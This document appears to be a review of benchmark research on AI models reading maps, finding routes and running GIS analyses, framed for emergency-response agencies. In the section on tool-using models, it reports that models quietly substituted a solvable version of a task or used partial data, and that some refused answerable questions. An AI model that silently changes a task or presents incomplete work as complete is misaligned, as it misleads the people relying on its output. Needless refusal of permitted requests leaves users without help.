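Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the legend of a Seattle rezoning map when asked which area borders Rezone Area 4 on the west. It found Area 4 by its blue hatching, followed its western edge and correctly identified the pink area next to it, but then matched pink to Rezone Area 5 instead of Area 6. Claude Sonnet 4 took the same steps and matched pink to the correct area. Gemini's error would be hard to notice in a zoning office, because Area 5 exists and the explanation sounds careful.

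The table doesn't show which step is hardest, because the questions require some steps much more often than others. Only 9% of the questions need the scale, yet mistakes with it made up nearly 10% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 17% of those questions right, compared with 64% for people. The table probably also understates reasoning errors. When an answer had several faults, Pyo and colleagues counted only the earliest, so if a model misread the legend and then confused "touching" with "inside", the table lists only the legend error.

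Surprisingly, the models did better with several maps than with one. GPT-5 scored 46% on questions that needed two or more maps and 24% on questions that needed one. Lining up maps causes many errors, but it can't be the main reason for the low scores.

### Symbols, labels and scale bars one at a time

Testing each step separately shows more directly where a model fails. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,251 questions about OpenStreetMap maps of San Jose, Manchester and Melbourne.

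In the symbol test, models saw one map feature on its own and chose its meaning from five options, some of them selected to look alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, identified 82% of the point symbols but only 41% of the line styles and 39% of the area colours and patterns. The models had no legend, so the test measures how well they remember OpenStreetMap's drawing conventions. Zoning maps consist mostly of coloured areas but normally come with a key, so the 39% figure may not reflect how well models would read them.

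In the label task, the models listed the names of all features of one type on a map, such as restaurants or car parks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and extra names. Ung and colleagues checked half of the wrong lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the strongest open model on this task. Each model had invented a name only once or twice. Most mistakes were misread letters or correctly read names assigned to the wrong type, such as a fast-food outlet listed as a restaurant.

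Counting was less reliable. Even the best models were accurate mainly when there were only one or two items to count, and they undercounted more as the number rose. *MapVerse* (2026), a later test on varied real-world maps, also found a sharp drop on counting questions. A dispatcher who asks a model how many shelters a map shows should therefore check the total by hand.

The scale test is the clearest example of a model reading a map's labels correctly but still getting the answer wrong. Each map had a blue route between two markers, and the model had to estimate the route's length. OpenAI's o1 did best overall, but its average error was between 32% and 52%, depending on the units and how winding the route was. Ung and colleagues checked 50 of o1's answers and found that it had read the number and unit on the scale bar correctly in 84% of them. Most of the error must therefore have come later,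 in tracing the route and comparing its length with the bar.

Models also had trouble saying where a marker was. Ung and colleagues placed each marker at the junction of two named roads and asked for both names. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 60% right overall, with 47% on the widest view and 74% on the closest. Even on the closest view, a dispatcher relying on it would get the wrong junction about a quarter of the time.

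### Matching a map to a street

Crews on the ground also have to turn the map in their heads to match what they see. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) tests this with pairs of images from road junctions in 32 cities. One image is an overhead map with north at the top and an arrow along each road, and the other is a photograph taken from the junction. The model has to say which arrow matches the direction the camera was facing. Random guessing would score 31%.

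Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47%, GPT-5 57% and Gemini 3 Pro 65%. The human average was 72%, and one expert scored 95%.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro still trails ordinary people depends on which volunteers are counted. Ten volunteers finished all 200 questions in the human test, but the 72% average covers only eight of them. Shin and colleagues excluded the other two, who scored 42% and 22%, because their answers agreed with nobody else's. One had misunderstood the marker on the map and reversed every direction. With those two included, the average is 64%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's score. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring spatial ability, but a real crew can misread a map in the same way. The expert who scored 95% helped build the test, so that figure is more of an upper limit than a typical score.

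People still did better than Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest junctions. In the slowest third of questions, ranked by how long people took, people got 63% right and the model got 50%. The model also scored lower where three roads met at nearly equal angles (59%) than at ordinary T-junctions (73%). People took about 15 seconds on both types.

Shin and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for wrong answers to hard questions. Often the model had described the buildings in the photograph correctly but put them on the wrong side of the road on the map. In other cases, it relied on shadows or roof colours, which change over time, or placed a swimming pool at the junction when it was several houses away. Sometimes it stated the correct left–right relation and then rejected it. These examples suggest that seeing the landmarks wasn't the main problem. But the researchers didn't count how often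 each error occurred, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

*MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 multiple-choice questions about travel and navigation in 180 cities. No model scored above 67%, and all were more than 20% behind people. Some questions supplied text or access to a mapping service instead of an image, and according to Ung and colleagues, the models did worse with images. The multiple-choice format made it hard to tell which step had failed.

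*MapQA*, from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, shares its name with two older tests. It used over 4,200 open-ended questions and found a larger gap between people and models. People got more than 91% right, the best commercial models barely half of that, and open models typically less than 30%. These totals don't separate the steps either.

*OmniMapBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of progress. It tested older and newer models on the same 2,096 questions about 1,603 maps, from building plans to terrain maps. GPT-4o scored 31%, GPT-5 57%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%. An open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 72%. Without the images, the average score for three models fell from 59% to 23%, so they were using the maps.

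Chen and colleagues give no human score, so their test can't show how much of the gap between models and people remains. The results for FRIEDA and CartoMapQA come from 2025 models and probably understate what current models can do. A model that improved by 14 points on OmniMapBench won't necessarily improve by the same amount on maps from planning reports.

OmniMapBench has three levels of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 88% right when it only had to read something off the map, 82% when it needed one step of reasoning and 63% when it needed several. Chen and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the main bottleneck, but errors in reading the map could also explain the drop. If a question requires three or four separate readings and each is right 88% of the time, a model that reasons perfectly will still get only 60–68% of the answers right.

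*MapReason-OSM* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a reasoning failure. The seven models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, recognised icons and their positions almost perfectly. But all seven did no better than chance at choosing where to place a pin when the answer depended on distance by road. Comparing distances by road is also what makes finding a route difficult.

### Reading a label but attaching it to the wrong line

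A November 2026 experiment in *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) shows that even the newest models can read a number correctly and still misuse it. The experiment used contour lines, which join points of equal height. If a point lies inside a closed ring marked 900 metres, and a larger ring around it is marked 890 metres, the ground rises towards the point, so it is on a hill. If the numbers are swapped, the point is in a hollow.

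Kawakatsu and colleagues asked models whether a point on a map was higher or lower than most of its surroundings, so guessing would score 50%. They drew each map in two versions, changing only where each number sat along its line. In one version, the number closest to the point belonged to the inner ring, and in the other it belonged to the outer ring. A model that takes the closest number will get the first version right and the second wrong.

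| Model | Closest number is on the inner ring | Closest number is on the outer ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

Two of the researchers gave the right answer 107 times out of 108 on a sample that included both versions. They knew what the test was about, so an ordinary map reader might do worse, but the maps were readable. GPT-6 Luna's 21% is far below chance, so it was usually following the closest number rather than guessing.

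To check whether the models had simply misread the numbers, Kawakatsu and colleagues asked ten open models to copy them out. They then looked only at maps where a model had copied both numbers correctly in both versions. The drop remained significant in seven of the eight models they could test this way. Explaining that a number gives the height of the line it sits on didn't remove the drop, and neither did a tool that supplied the correct height. Gemma-4 31B got only 48% right when the closest number was on the outer ring, even on maps where the tool had given it the correct height.

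Cropping the map around the point helped the newest models. When the misleading number was closest, scores rose to 99% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 93% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 81% for Claude Opus 5.5. Enlarging the whole image helped less, so the benefit probably came from removing the other lines. Cropping is an easy precaution for an agency, though it didn't work for the open models.

It is less clear how often this error would matter on ordinary maps. Kawakatsu and colleagues designed their maps to provoke it. On contour maps of Japan with automatically placed labels, the closest number was on the next labelled ring outward at only about 6% of the points they checked. They also tested the ten open models on these maps at 120 points where the closest number was misleading, and only one model did significantly worse there than at other points. But reading a flood map with water levels printed along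 its lines requires the same skill, and taking the number from the next line could make a house look safe when it isn't.

An agency that has the data behind a map can avoid some of these problems by giving the model both. *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026) tested 22 models on maps that shade each region according to a number, such as its population. Average accuracy with both the map and the data was 14.8% higher than with the map alone and 6.0% higher than with the data alone.

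### Clean maps and no deadline

Most of these tests use maps that are easier to read than those in an emergency. Ung and colleagues made new maps from a database, and Chen and colleagues discarded images that were too blurred or too small. Pyo and colleagues used real documents, but they removed 61 questions their annotators couldn't agree on and included only maps with Latin lettering. A photograph of a creased map taken in a vehicle at night would be harder to read, as would a scanned planning order with handwritten changes. *MapVerse* is an exception because it also tests low-resolution and damaged images, which can lower accuracy substantially.

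None of these tests had a time limit. Pyo and colleagues ran the commercial models at their maximum reasoning setting, which can be slow. A dispatcher may have to choose a faster, less accurate setting.

The official answers are also correct only if the map is accurate, which it may not be after a disaster. Nearly every question can be answered from the map, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model will flag an illegible label or an area the map doesn't cover.

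## Tests of finding routes

A route is usable only if its road segments connect and each one exists, is open and allows travel in the right direction. The best models tested in 2026 can usually connect two points on a simple street map, but when the map shows a closed road, roughly 40–50% of their routes are unusable.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model directs an ambulance along 20 road segments and gets 19 right. The wrong one might be a false connection (such as a turn onto a road that actually passes underneath), a closed bridge, or a one-way street entered from the wrong end. In each case the crew has to stop and find another way to the hospital, even though the other 19 segments were correct. A needless detour is less serious because it only delays the ambulance.

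If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is $p^n$. With 98% accuracy per step and 20 steps, that is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If a model gets 98% of steps right when each is scored separately, and its errors are independent, about one 20-step route in three will contain an error. To get 99% of these routes fully right, the model would need to get 99.95% of steps right, or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

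Real errors may not be independent, so the share of perfect routes could range from 60%, if no route had more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same few routes.

Older results from *GridRoute* (2025), which tested models on square grids of increasing size, show both patterns. Qwen2.5-7B found feasible routes 48%, 25% and 13% of the time on grids 10, 20 and 30 squares wide. These rates are close to the 48%, 23% and 11% expected if errors are independent and route length grows in proportion to grid width. GPT-4 scored 76%, 61% and 62%, but the same assumptions would give 44% on the largest grid. The 67% figure is therefore a useful warning about long routes, but it can't replace testing whole routes.

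### Metro and tourist maps

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonMap*, gave models detailed transit maps and asked how to get from one station to another. The 312 test questions covered 11 cities. A route counted as correct only if it started and ended at the right stations, named real lines, used stations on those lines, and began each leg where the previous one ended.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the 16 models, scoring 63% on short questions and 59% on long ones, which also asked about the stops along the way. GPT-4o scored 41% and 43%. These scores weight harder questions up to three times as heavily as easy ones. But 58% of the questions required no change of line, so even o3's score is modest. The accuracy check ignored the list of intermediate stops, so the long questions were no stricter a test of the route than the short ones.

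Feng and colleagues also used a second measure, the map score, which gives partial credit. Under the rules in the supplement to *ReasonMap*, a correct answer to a short question about a direct trip earns 15 points, and an answer that names the wrong line but copies the two stations from the question still earns 3. Each correct line name is worth two points, yet o3 averaged only 0.32 points for line names while giving valid routes 63% of the time, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many correct names. The accuracy figures are therefore more useful.

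On a map of Rome's metro, Skywork-R1V correctly placed Ponte Mammolo station on Line B but then concluded that the line didn't connect it to Santa Maria del Soccorso, the next stop. In other cases, models confused lines with similar colours, or found the right route and then rejected it.

Models did better when Feng and colleagues replaced the picture with a written list of lines and stations. One version of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 scored 85% on short questions about Beijing and 94% on those about Hangzhou. With images, it had scored 43% across all the test cities, but Beijing and Hangzhou may not be typical of them.

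Shang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *MapTab*, tested newer models on metro maps and on simpler maps of tourist attractions. They counted a route as fully correct only if it matched one of the best possible routes. Their partial score measured how much of the route was right before the first mistake. These are the results from the map alone, in per cent:

| | Metro, fully correct | Metro, partial | Tourist, fully correct | Tourist, partial |
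| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 85.1 | – | 91.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 43.6 | 64.3 | 68.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 11.6 | 29.2 | 42.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 25.6 | 16.9 | 41.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 19.3 |

Partial credit hides unusable routes. Phi-4 earned nearly 10% on metro maps without producing a single correct route. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 65% does not show that it usually gets people to their destination, since its failed metro routes were correct for only about the first 38% of the way on average. The strict score, by contrast, rejects usable routes that are slightly longer than the best one. Neither score measures the share of routes a passenger could actually follow, which is what a transport agency would want to know.

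The human figures come from the researchers themselves, who had scratch paper and calculators, so ordinary passengers might do worse. In a harder version of the test, the best route depended on factors such as time, price and comfort, which a table listed for each station and connection. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 69.5% on metro maps in this version, above the researchers' 62.2%, but only 58.0% on tourist maps, where the researchers scored 72.8%. It did better on metro maps with the table than without it, probably because the table also gave the station names.

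Smaller models often ignored the conditions in the question. When the route that best met the conditions was also the shortest, Qwen3-VL-8B found it 26% of the time on metro maps and 40% on tourist maps. When a longer route met them best, the figures fell to 3% and 11%. A dispatcher who asks such a model for the safest route may get a short one instead. Shang and colleagues found that the same model's most common mistakes on metro maps were getting the connections wrong (38% of failed answers) and searching them badly (36%), followed by misreading the map (21%).

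### One-way streets and closed roads

*MapReason-OSM*, introduced in the previous section for its pin-placement test, includes closed bridges and one-way streets, which metro maps lack. Its maps show the downtowns of ten US cities, with lettered and numbered markers at junctions. The model receives only the picture and answers with a list of markers. A program then traces that list on a hidden graph of the real streets and checks whether the route is legal.

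These are the shares of legal routes for four of the seven models, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing through a required point | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Obeying one-way streets | 98 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Avoiding stairs | 74 | 70 | 73 | 30 |
| Avoiding a closed road | 56 | 57 | 63 | 35 |
| Avoiding a closed road and a hazard zone | 50 | 59 | 61 | 37 |

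The last two rows matter most for emergency work. Every closure in the test forces a detour, so a model that overlooks the red cross on the map gets the question wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models chosen for their reasoning, did no better at this than the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The 98% in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the model doesn't have to name every street. The program fills in the path between one marker and the next. If it fills each gap with the shortest legal path, a model can pass by listing only the start, the required point and the destination. That would explain why GPT-4o mini, a weak model from 2024, matches GPT-5.5 on this task but falls far behind when it has to avoid stairs or closures. It would also make the one-way test a poor measure of whether a model can read the arrows.

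A legal route can also be much longer than necessary, and these percentages don't reflect that.

Models often gave a different route when shown the same junctions at a different zoom level, even though every marker and symbol was visible in both pictures. Averaged over the models, the two routes often shared only 52–67% of their streets. Some of these differences are harmless, since two different routes can both be legal. But a dispatcher who zooms in to check a route may get a different one.

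### Google's training data for tracing routes

Models from 2024 were poor at finding their way around illustrated maps of zoos, malls and parks. Xing, Xie and colleagues tested four such models on MapBench, a set of 100 maps, in *Can Large Vision Language Models Read Maps Like a Human?* (2025). The average route was between 1.2 and 4.2 times as long as the shortest one, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of map. GPT-4o's averages ranged from 1.4 to 2.8.

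Those ratios probably overstate how well the models did, because many answers contained no valid route and so had no length to compare. Xing and colleagues also used GPT-4o to generate the questions and dropped those that produced no valid response, which removed some of the hardest cases.

Google researchers then tried to teach the skill directly. Panagopoulou and Goyal (2026), in *Teaching AI to read a map*, argue that models see many pictures of paths in training but rarely see examples showing that a route must be connected and can't pass through walls. Tracing millions of routes by hand would cost too much, so they generated maps and routes automatically:

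1. A language model writes descriptions of imaginary places, such as a shopping mall with a central food court, and an image generator draws them as maps.
2. Software groups the pixels by colour, and another model judges which colours mark the walkways.
3. Software turns the walkways into a graph.
4. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path between two random points, and a further model rejects paths that look wrong.

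Google released 2 million examples made this way in February 2026. The training experiment used a smaller set of 23,000 paths on 4,000 maps, which *MapTrace* (Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. The data contain some errors. People who inspected 200 of the examples rated 58% as high quality and 18% as low quality.

The trained models were then tested on 96 of Xing and colleagues' real maps. The main measure is the distance between matched points along the model's line and the correct path, so lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 1.29 to 0.87, a drop of about a third, and Gemma 3 27B improved from 1.29 to 1.13. Gemma's "success rate" rose from 88.3% to 94.7%, while Gemini's barely changed, from 98.1% to 98.3%.

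"Success" here means only that the model returned coordinates the program could read and compare, so a line through the lion enclosure counts. A line that runs just inside a wall can also score well on the distance measure, because it can be very close to the correct path. The training clearly brought the lines closer to the correct routes, but neither number measures how many of them a visitor could walk.

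Panagopoulou and colleagues also tried a simple program that picks out paths by colour, without machine learning. Its average error was 0.79, lower than either trained model's. However, it returned a path for only 73.4% of the questions, and the ones it missed may have been harder. A similar effect may hide some of the benefit of training, since a model can raise its average error by starting to answer harder questions.

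### Guiding people out of danger

*Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tested how well language models give directions in simulated evacuations of nine imaginary towns. One model acts as the operator and has an overhead view of the whole town. It sends messages to three civilians, also played by models, who see only their immediate surroundings. The town contains 12 threats.

On each turn, every civilian moves to a neighbouring point on the map. Civilians are counted as saved if they reach an exit, lost if they meet a threat, and timed out if they have done neither after 20 turns. The operator either writes to each civilian separately or broadcasts one message to all of them.

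GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in the study, though cost limited its test to one easy and one hard town, with stationary threats. With short individual messages in the hard town, it saved 57.7% of civilians and lost 2.3%, while 40% timed out. Messages that described nearby threats and exits before giving the next step raised the share saved to 65.6%. The best broadcast version saved 54.6%. In the easy town, individual messages saved about 80%.

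Gonella and colleagues treat a timeout as acceptable because the civilian is unharmed. That makes sense in a simulation where the danger doesn't move, but many of those people would be in serious trouble in a spreading wildfire. When the researchers let the threats move at random, the share of civilians lost with Gemma 3 27B's short individual messages rose from 15.7% to 45.6% in the easy towns.

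The study also allows a rough comparison with an ordinary algorithm. Before accepting each starting position, a simple search program checked that every civilian had a path to an exit that avoided all the threats. If the threats stay still and the paths fit within 20 turns, an operator could save everyone by reading out those paths to obedient civilians. GPT-5.4 saved about two-thirds of the civilians in the hard town. Some of that gap may come from the models playing the civilians, which could misunderstand or ignore good directions.

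Many of the timeouts came from sending people back and forth. Gemma did this most when it received a written list of connections as well as the picture. In 68% of the steps checked from timed-out runs with detailed messages, it sent the civilian back to where they had been two turns earlier.

A list of connections didn't help Gemma, even though written lists helped models a lot with metro maps. The form of the list may explain the difference. A metro list gives the stations on each line in order, while this one gave only the neighbours of each point, labelled with shuffled numbers. An agency therefore can't assume that adding map data to a prompt will improve the directions.

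Real evacuations would be harder than this test, in which the operator always knows where every threat is and the civilians can't panic or ask questions. Gonella and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable enough to work alone, and suggest using them to draft messages for a human operator to check.

None of these studies tests ambulance trips on real streets with live closures. GeoDisaster, a test discussed later with other disaster-response work, does include flood-safe routes.

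### Passing the request to a routing service

In all the tests above, the model has to work out the route itself. A model can instead pass the start, destination and any conditions to a routing service, which runs a shortest-path algorithm on stored road data and so can't return a junction that isn't in the data. For most of these tests, an ordinary algorithm with access to the graph produced or checked the official answers. A model is more useful when the map is available only as a picture, or when a caller's words have to be turned into a request for the routing service.

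*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this second job with 100,000 requests based on questions people had asked Amap, a large Chinese map service. The models could call Amap's tools, but received recorded replies so that changing traffic wouldn't affect the comparison. They handled basic route requests competently but struggled when the user added preferences or conditions, such as a road to avoid. In an emergency, the condition may be the most important part of the request. Song and colleagues also removed ambiguous questions, so emergency calls are likely to be less clear than the requests tested.

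The wildfire app BEACON shows how a developer might handle conditions more safely. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the app as an assistant that talks to users in their own language but leaves the routing to OpenRouteService. The app sends that service the outlines of fires and other dangerous areas as polygons that no route may cross. In trials with a fire near Montrose County, Colorado, the routes avoided every active fire area. The commercial routing services that the team tried returned routes through areas the team had excluded. The trials show that BEACON's design can work, but the team doesn't report how many it ran, so the failure rate is unknown.

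Even with a routing service, a request can go wrong at several points:

1. The model may not call the service at all. If BEACON's software for working out what the user wants fails, the model answers without its tools. It then relies on information from the start of the session, and the fire may have crossed the road since.
2. It may look up the wrong place, such as a hospital with the same name in another town.
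3. It may leave out a condition. "Get me to the hospital, but the river bridge is closed" can become a plain request for the fastest route. A fire engine also needs its height and weight in the request, or it may get a route meant for cars.
4. The service may ignore the condition, or its road data may not include the closure.
5. The model may change the directions when it reports them. For languages that OpenRouteService doesn't support, BEACON uses a language model to translate each instruction, and one "left" translated as "right" breaks the route.

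A route that goes to the wrong hospital or over a closed bridge can be harder to notice as an error than a made-up street, because the route is real and connected and looks fine on a map. Wrong directions have already led hikers and drivers astray, as a later section describes.

Strict conditions can also exclude usable routes. BEACON's forbidden areas include evacuation zones as well as fires, but a person who has just received an evacuation order is usually inside one of those zones. Unless the software makes an exception for the starting point, it may find no route even when the road out is clear. When BEACON finds no safe route, it tells the user to call 911, which is much better than inventing a route. However, the emergency operator then needs a way to find out whether the road is actually blocked or the software has excluded it.

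## Tests of models with mapping software and code

Letting a model use a GIS or run its own code makes it much more accurate, but still not reliable. In 2026 tests that supplied both code and the correct facts, the best models still missed a quarter to a third of the questions. On tasks from working GIS analysts, the best model produced the right file about a third of the time. In many of these failures, the code runs without an error but computes the wrong thing.

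### Missing facts and failed computation

A model with tools can fail because it lacks facts, such as where two towns are, or because it miscalculates with the facts it has. In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories. They took the places from three geographic databases, wrote 65 question templates and ran a database query to get each reference answer. They sampled places by population density and national income level so that rich cities would not dominate.

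Nine models answered under several conditions. In some runs they had only the question. In others they could write and run Python code while looking places up in the databases or on the web. In a third group of runs, the prompt already contained the correct facts, such as the coordinates of both towns, so missing knowledge couldn't explain a wrong answer. These are the scores of four models on 4,979 of the English questions, in per cent:

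| Condition | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 18.5 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 22.7 |
| Web search and code | 23.2 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| Database lookup and code | 49.0 | 47.0 | 40.7 | 29.5 |
| Correct facts, no code | 49.1 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 57.0 |
| Correct facts and code | 65.3 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 60.2 |

Without outside facts, no model scored above 28.8%, the score from always giving the most common answer to each kind of question. Refusals count as errors, which lowers the scores of models that often decline to answer. Without outside facts, gpt-oss-120B answered only 24% of the questions but got 52% of those right, while Gemini 3 Flash answered about 93% and got 24% of those right, so a dispatcher would be safer with gpt-oss-120B. Even the correct answers are weak evidence of knowledge, since 63–91% of them (depending on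 the model) were to yes/no questions.

Looking up the facts was a large part of the difficulty. When they had to look facts up in a database, most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) were only 51–75% as accurate as when the facts were in the prompt. On average, the nine models ran out of steps on 22% of the questions before giving an answer.

With correct facts and code, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.3%, the best of the nine models. More written reasoning raised the top score only to about 68%. Böckling and colleagues conclude that computation is the bottleneck, which is mostly right, but some of the shortfall was technical. For three models, the supplied facts were too long for the input on 9–20% of the questions. On the 3,619 questions that caused no technical failure for any model, the best score was 75%. Those questions may also be easier, since the ones that didn't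 fit probably involved the most complicated shapes.

A bigger limitation is the choice of models. Eight were open-weight models that a university could run itself, and the ninth, Gemini 3 Flash, is a small, fast model. The only stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered a separate sample of 109 questions with the correct facts supplied, and got 73.4% right. Qwen3.8-27B got 52.9% on the same sample, or 64.2% with more reasoning. The sample was harder for Qwen than the full test, so Fable 5.1 would probably score above 73.4% on the full test. But with only 109 questions, Fable 5.1's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and it ran in its own software, which may explain part of its lead.

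### Grid codes, shapes and populations

With correct facts and code, the nine models averaged 86% on questions about coordinates and 85% on direction. They averaged 26% on shapes, 24% on what lies within a given distance, and 11% on grid codes.

A grid code is a short string that names one cell in a worldwide grid, so incidents are easy to group by area. The models did fairly well on geohash (63%), which interleaves the digits of latitude and longitude, but got only 20% on H3 and S2, which first project the Earth onto a solid with flat faces. No model can reliably do that projection in text alone, but free software can do it with one line of code.

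On 61% of the grid-code questions, the models called an H3 function that doesn't exist, usually because the library's developers had renamed it. For example, `geo_to_h3` is now `latlng_to_cell`. The error is easy to notice because the code stops, and an agency could largely prevent it by putting the current manual in the prompt. The 11% figure therefore reflects outdated training data more than spatial reasoning.

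More than half of the questions about what lies within a given distance asked for the population inside a circle, and the models almost never got these right. Planners make the same calculation when they estimate how many people live within 2 km of a chemical plant. But when all nine models fail a question, the question may be flawed. The official answer depends on how the query counts areas that are partly inside the circle, so a model could use a sensible method and still be marked wrong.

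Böckling and colleagues also report that wrong answers are usually wrong by a wide margin, but their error measure can't show this because it reaches its maximum as soon as a numerical answer falls outside the tolerance. A distance slightly outside the tolerance gets the same score as one ten times too long, and so does a refusal.

### Low-income regions and false premises

When given the facts, every model did better on high-income regions than on low-income ones, by 2.3 to 9.0 points after adjusting for the mix of questions. For the open-weight models, the gap was wider than when they answered from memory. This is surprising because the usual explanation for the gap is that models have read less about poorer places, in which case supplying the facts should narrow it. One possible reason is that the supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income regions, and so perhaps more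 detailed. An agency in a low-income country can't assume that supplying its own data to a model will close the gap.

About 8% of the questions assume something false, such as that a district has places of a certain type when it has none. With database lookup, the two Gemma and two gpt-oss models rejected 62–84% of these questions, but also wrongly refused 11–27% of comparable questions that did have an answer. The three Qwen models and GLM-4.7-Flash kept searching until they ran out of steps on 75–98% of the false-premise questions. This group includes Qwen3.8-27B, the most accurate model in the main test. If a dispatcher asks it for a shelter in a village without one, it may leave the dispatcher waiting instead of replying that there is none.

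### Choosing tools and rejecting impossible tasks

A request can also be impossible because the agency doesn't have the data. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) gave models 23 mapping and data functions and 202 tasks, some of them deliberately unsolvable. Models could call one of the functions to reject a task. Language models then judged each sequence of steps against a reference solution.

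On 53 tasks that needed spatial operations, GPT-4o matched the reference 42% of the time, the best result among the seven models in the first version of the test. On 54 tasks about heatmaps and contour lines, scores ranged from 6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 61% for o3-mini, probably because many of the heatmap tasks were unsolvable. Krechetova and Kochedykov found that o3-mini was very good at recognising such tasks, whereas the Claude models tended to give some solution. Skill at drawing heatmaps is unlikely to explain so large a gap, especially as o3-mini did worse than its rivals on easy tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to the heatmap and contour tasks averaged six steps more than the reference.

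The models' errors included using partial data and changing the task into one they could solve. A planner who asks for the flood risk of every school in a region could get a neat map that leaves out half the region. In a later version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy for the same reason. All these models are now old. They were also instructed not to ask the user questions, so the test can't show whether they would have asked for the missing data.

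*GeoAnalystBench* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could plan an analysis. Its 50 tasks came from tutorials and academic publications, and experts wrote out the steps for each. GPT-4o mini produced a valid workflow 95% of the time, and the small open model DeepSeek-R1-7B did so 48.5% of the time. A workflow counted as valid mainly if the reply contained a readable, complete list of steps, whether or not those steps gave the right result.

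One task was to find the most dangerous roads in Brevard County, Florida, from crash records. GPT-4o mini's steps were much like the expert's, but its code mapped clusters of crash points, while the expert's map rated each stretch of road. The model's map showed which areas had many crashes but not which roads were dangerous.

Later systems do much better on the same 50 tasks. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that inspects the data first, runs code in small pieces and corrects its own errors. The system completed an average of 97% of the tasks over three runs. But many of the tasks come from public tutorials, which the models may have seen in training.

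### Tasks from working analysts

Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a harder and more realistic test in *GISAgentBench*. They collected questions that professionals had asked on the forum GIS Stack Exchange and adapted them to new places and data, so that no published answer would fit. One task is to calculate what percentage of the land is park in each New York census tract plus the 400 metres around it. The 349 tasks need 12 operations on average and up to 43.

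Each model worked as an agent, calling one of 128 GIS functions, reading the result and choosing the next. To succeed, it had to produce a file that matched the official one within a small tolerance. A second score measured how close the file came. These are the results from July 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Correct file | Closeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5 | 60.6 |
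| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.3 | 38.0 |

Some of the failures were near misses that an analyst could still use, especially in long calculations on terrain data. About 14% of the wrong runs that Pothuri and colleagues examined were on tasks that every model failed in the same way, which they take as a sign of a problem with the task rather than with the models.

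Most of the remaining errors were in the plan. The models carried out 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks, because one missing step can spoil the result. A required operation was missing in 28% of the wrong runs, and 18% had operations in the wrong order. In 13%, the model chose a function that sounded right but computed something else. Only 3% of the wrong runs involved a failed function that the model couldn't get working again, so a user watching for error messages would miss nearly all of these failures.

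### Three silent errors

Some of the most dangerous mistakes involve a single number or label.

The first error is swapping latitude and longitude. London is at latitude 51.5, longitude −0.12. If a script passes the two numbers in the wrong order, the point moves to the Indian Ocean, hundreds of kilometres off Somalia. Latitude cannot exceed 90 degrees, so software can reject a swapped pair only if the original longitude is beyond 90 degrees east or west, as in Los Angeles (−118). For London, Lagos or New York, the swapped pair is still a valid point. A search for hospitals within 5 km of the wrong point then returns an empty list, which looks the same as the correct result for a place without hospitals.

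Checking distances may not reveal the swap either. *Spatial Data Science Languages* (2025) explains that swapping the coordinates leaves every distance unchanged if a program treats them as positions on a flat grid. The rules on coordinate order may also become harder to follow. GeoJSON always puts longitude first and supports only one coordinate reference system. According to OGC (2025), a standards body for map data, GeoJSON's planned successor will allow other systems and follow OGC's own policy on order.

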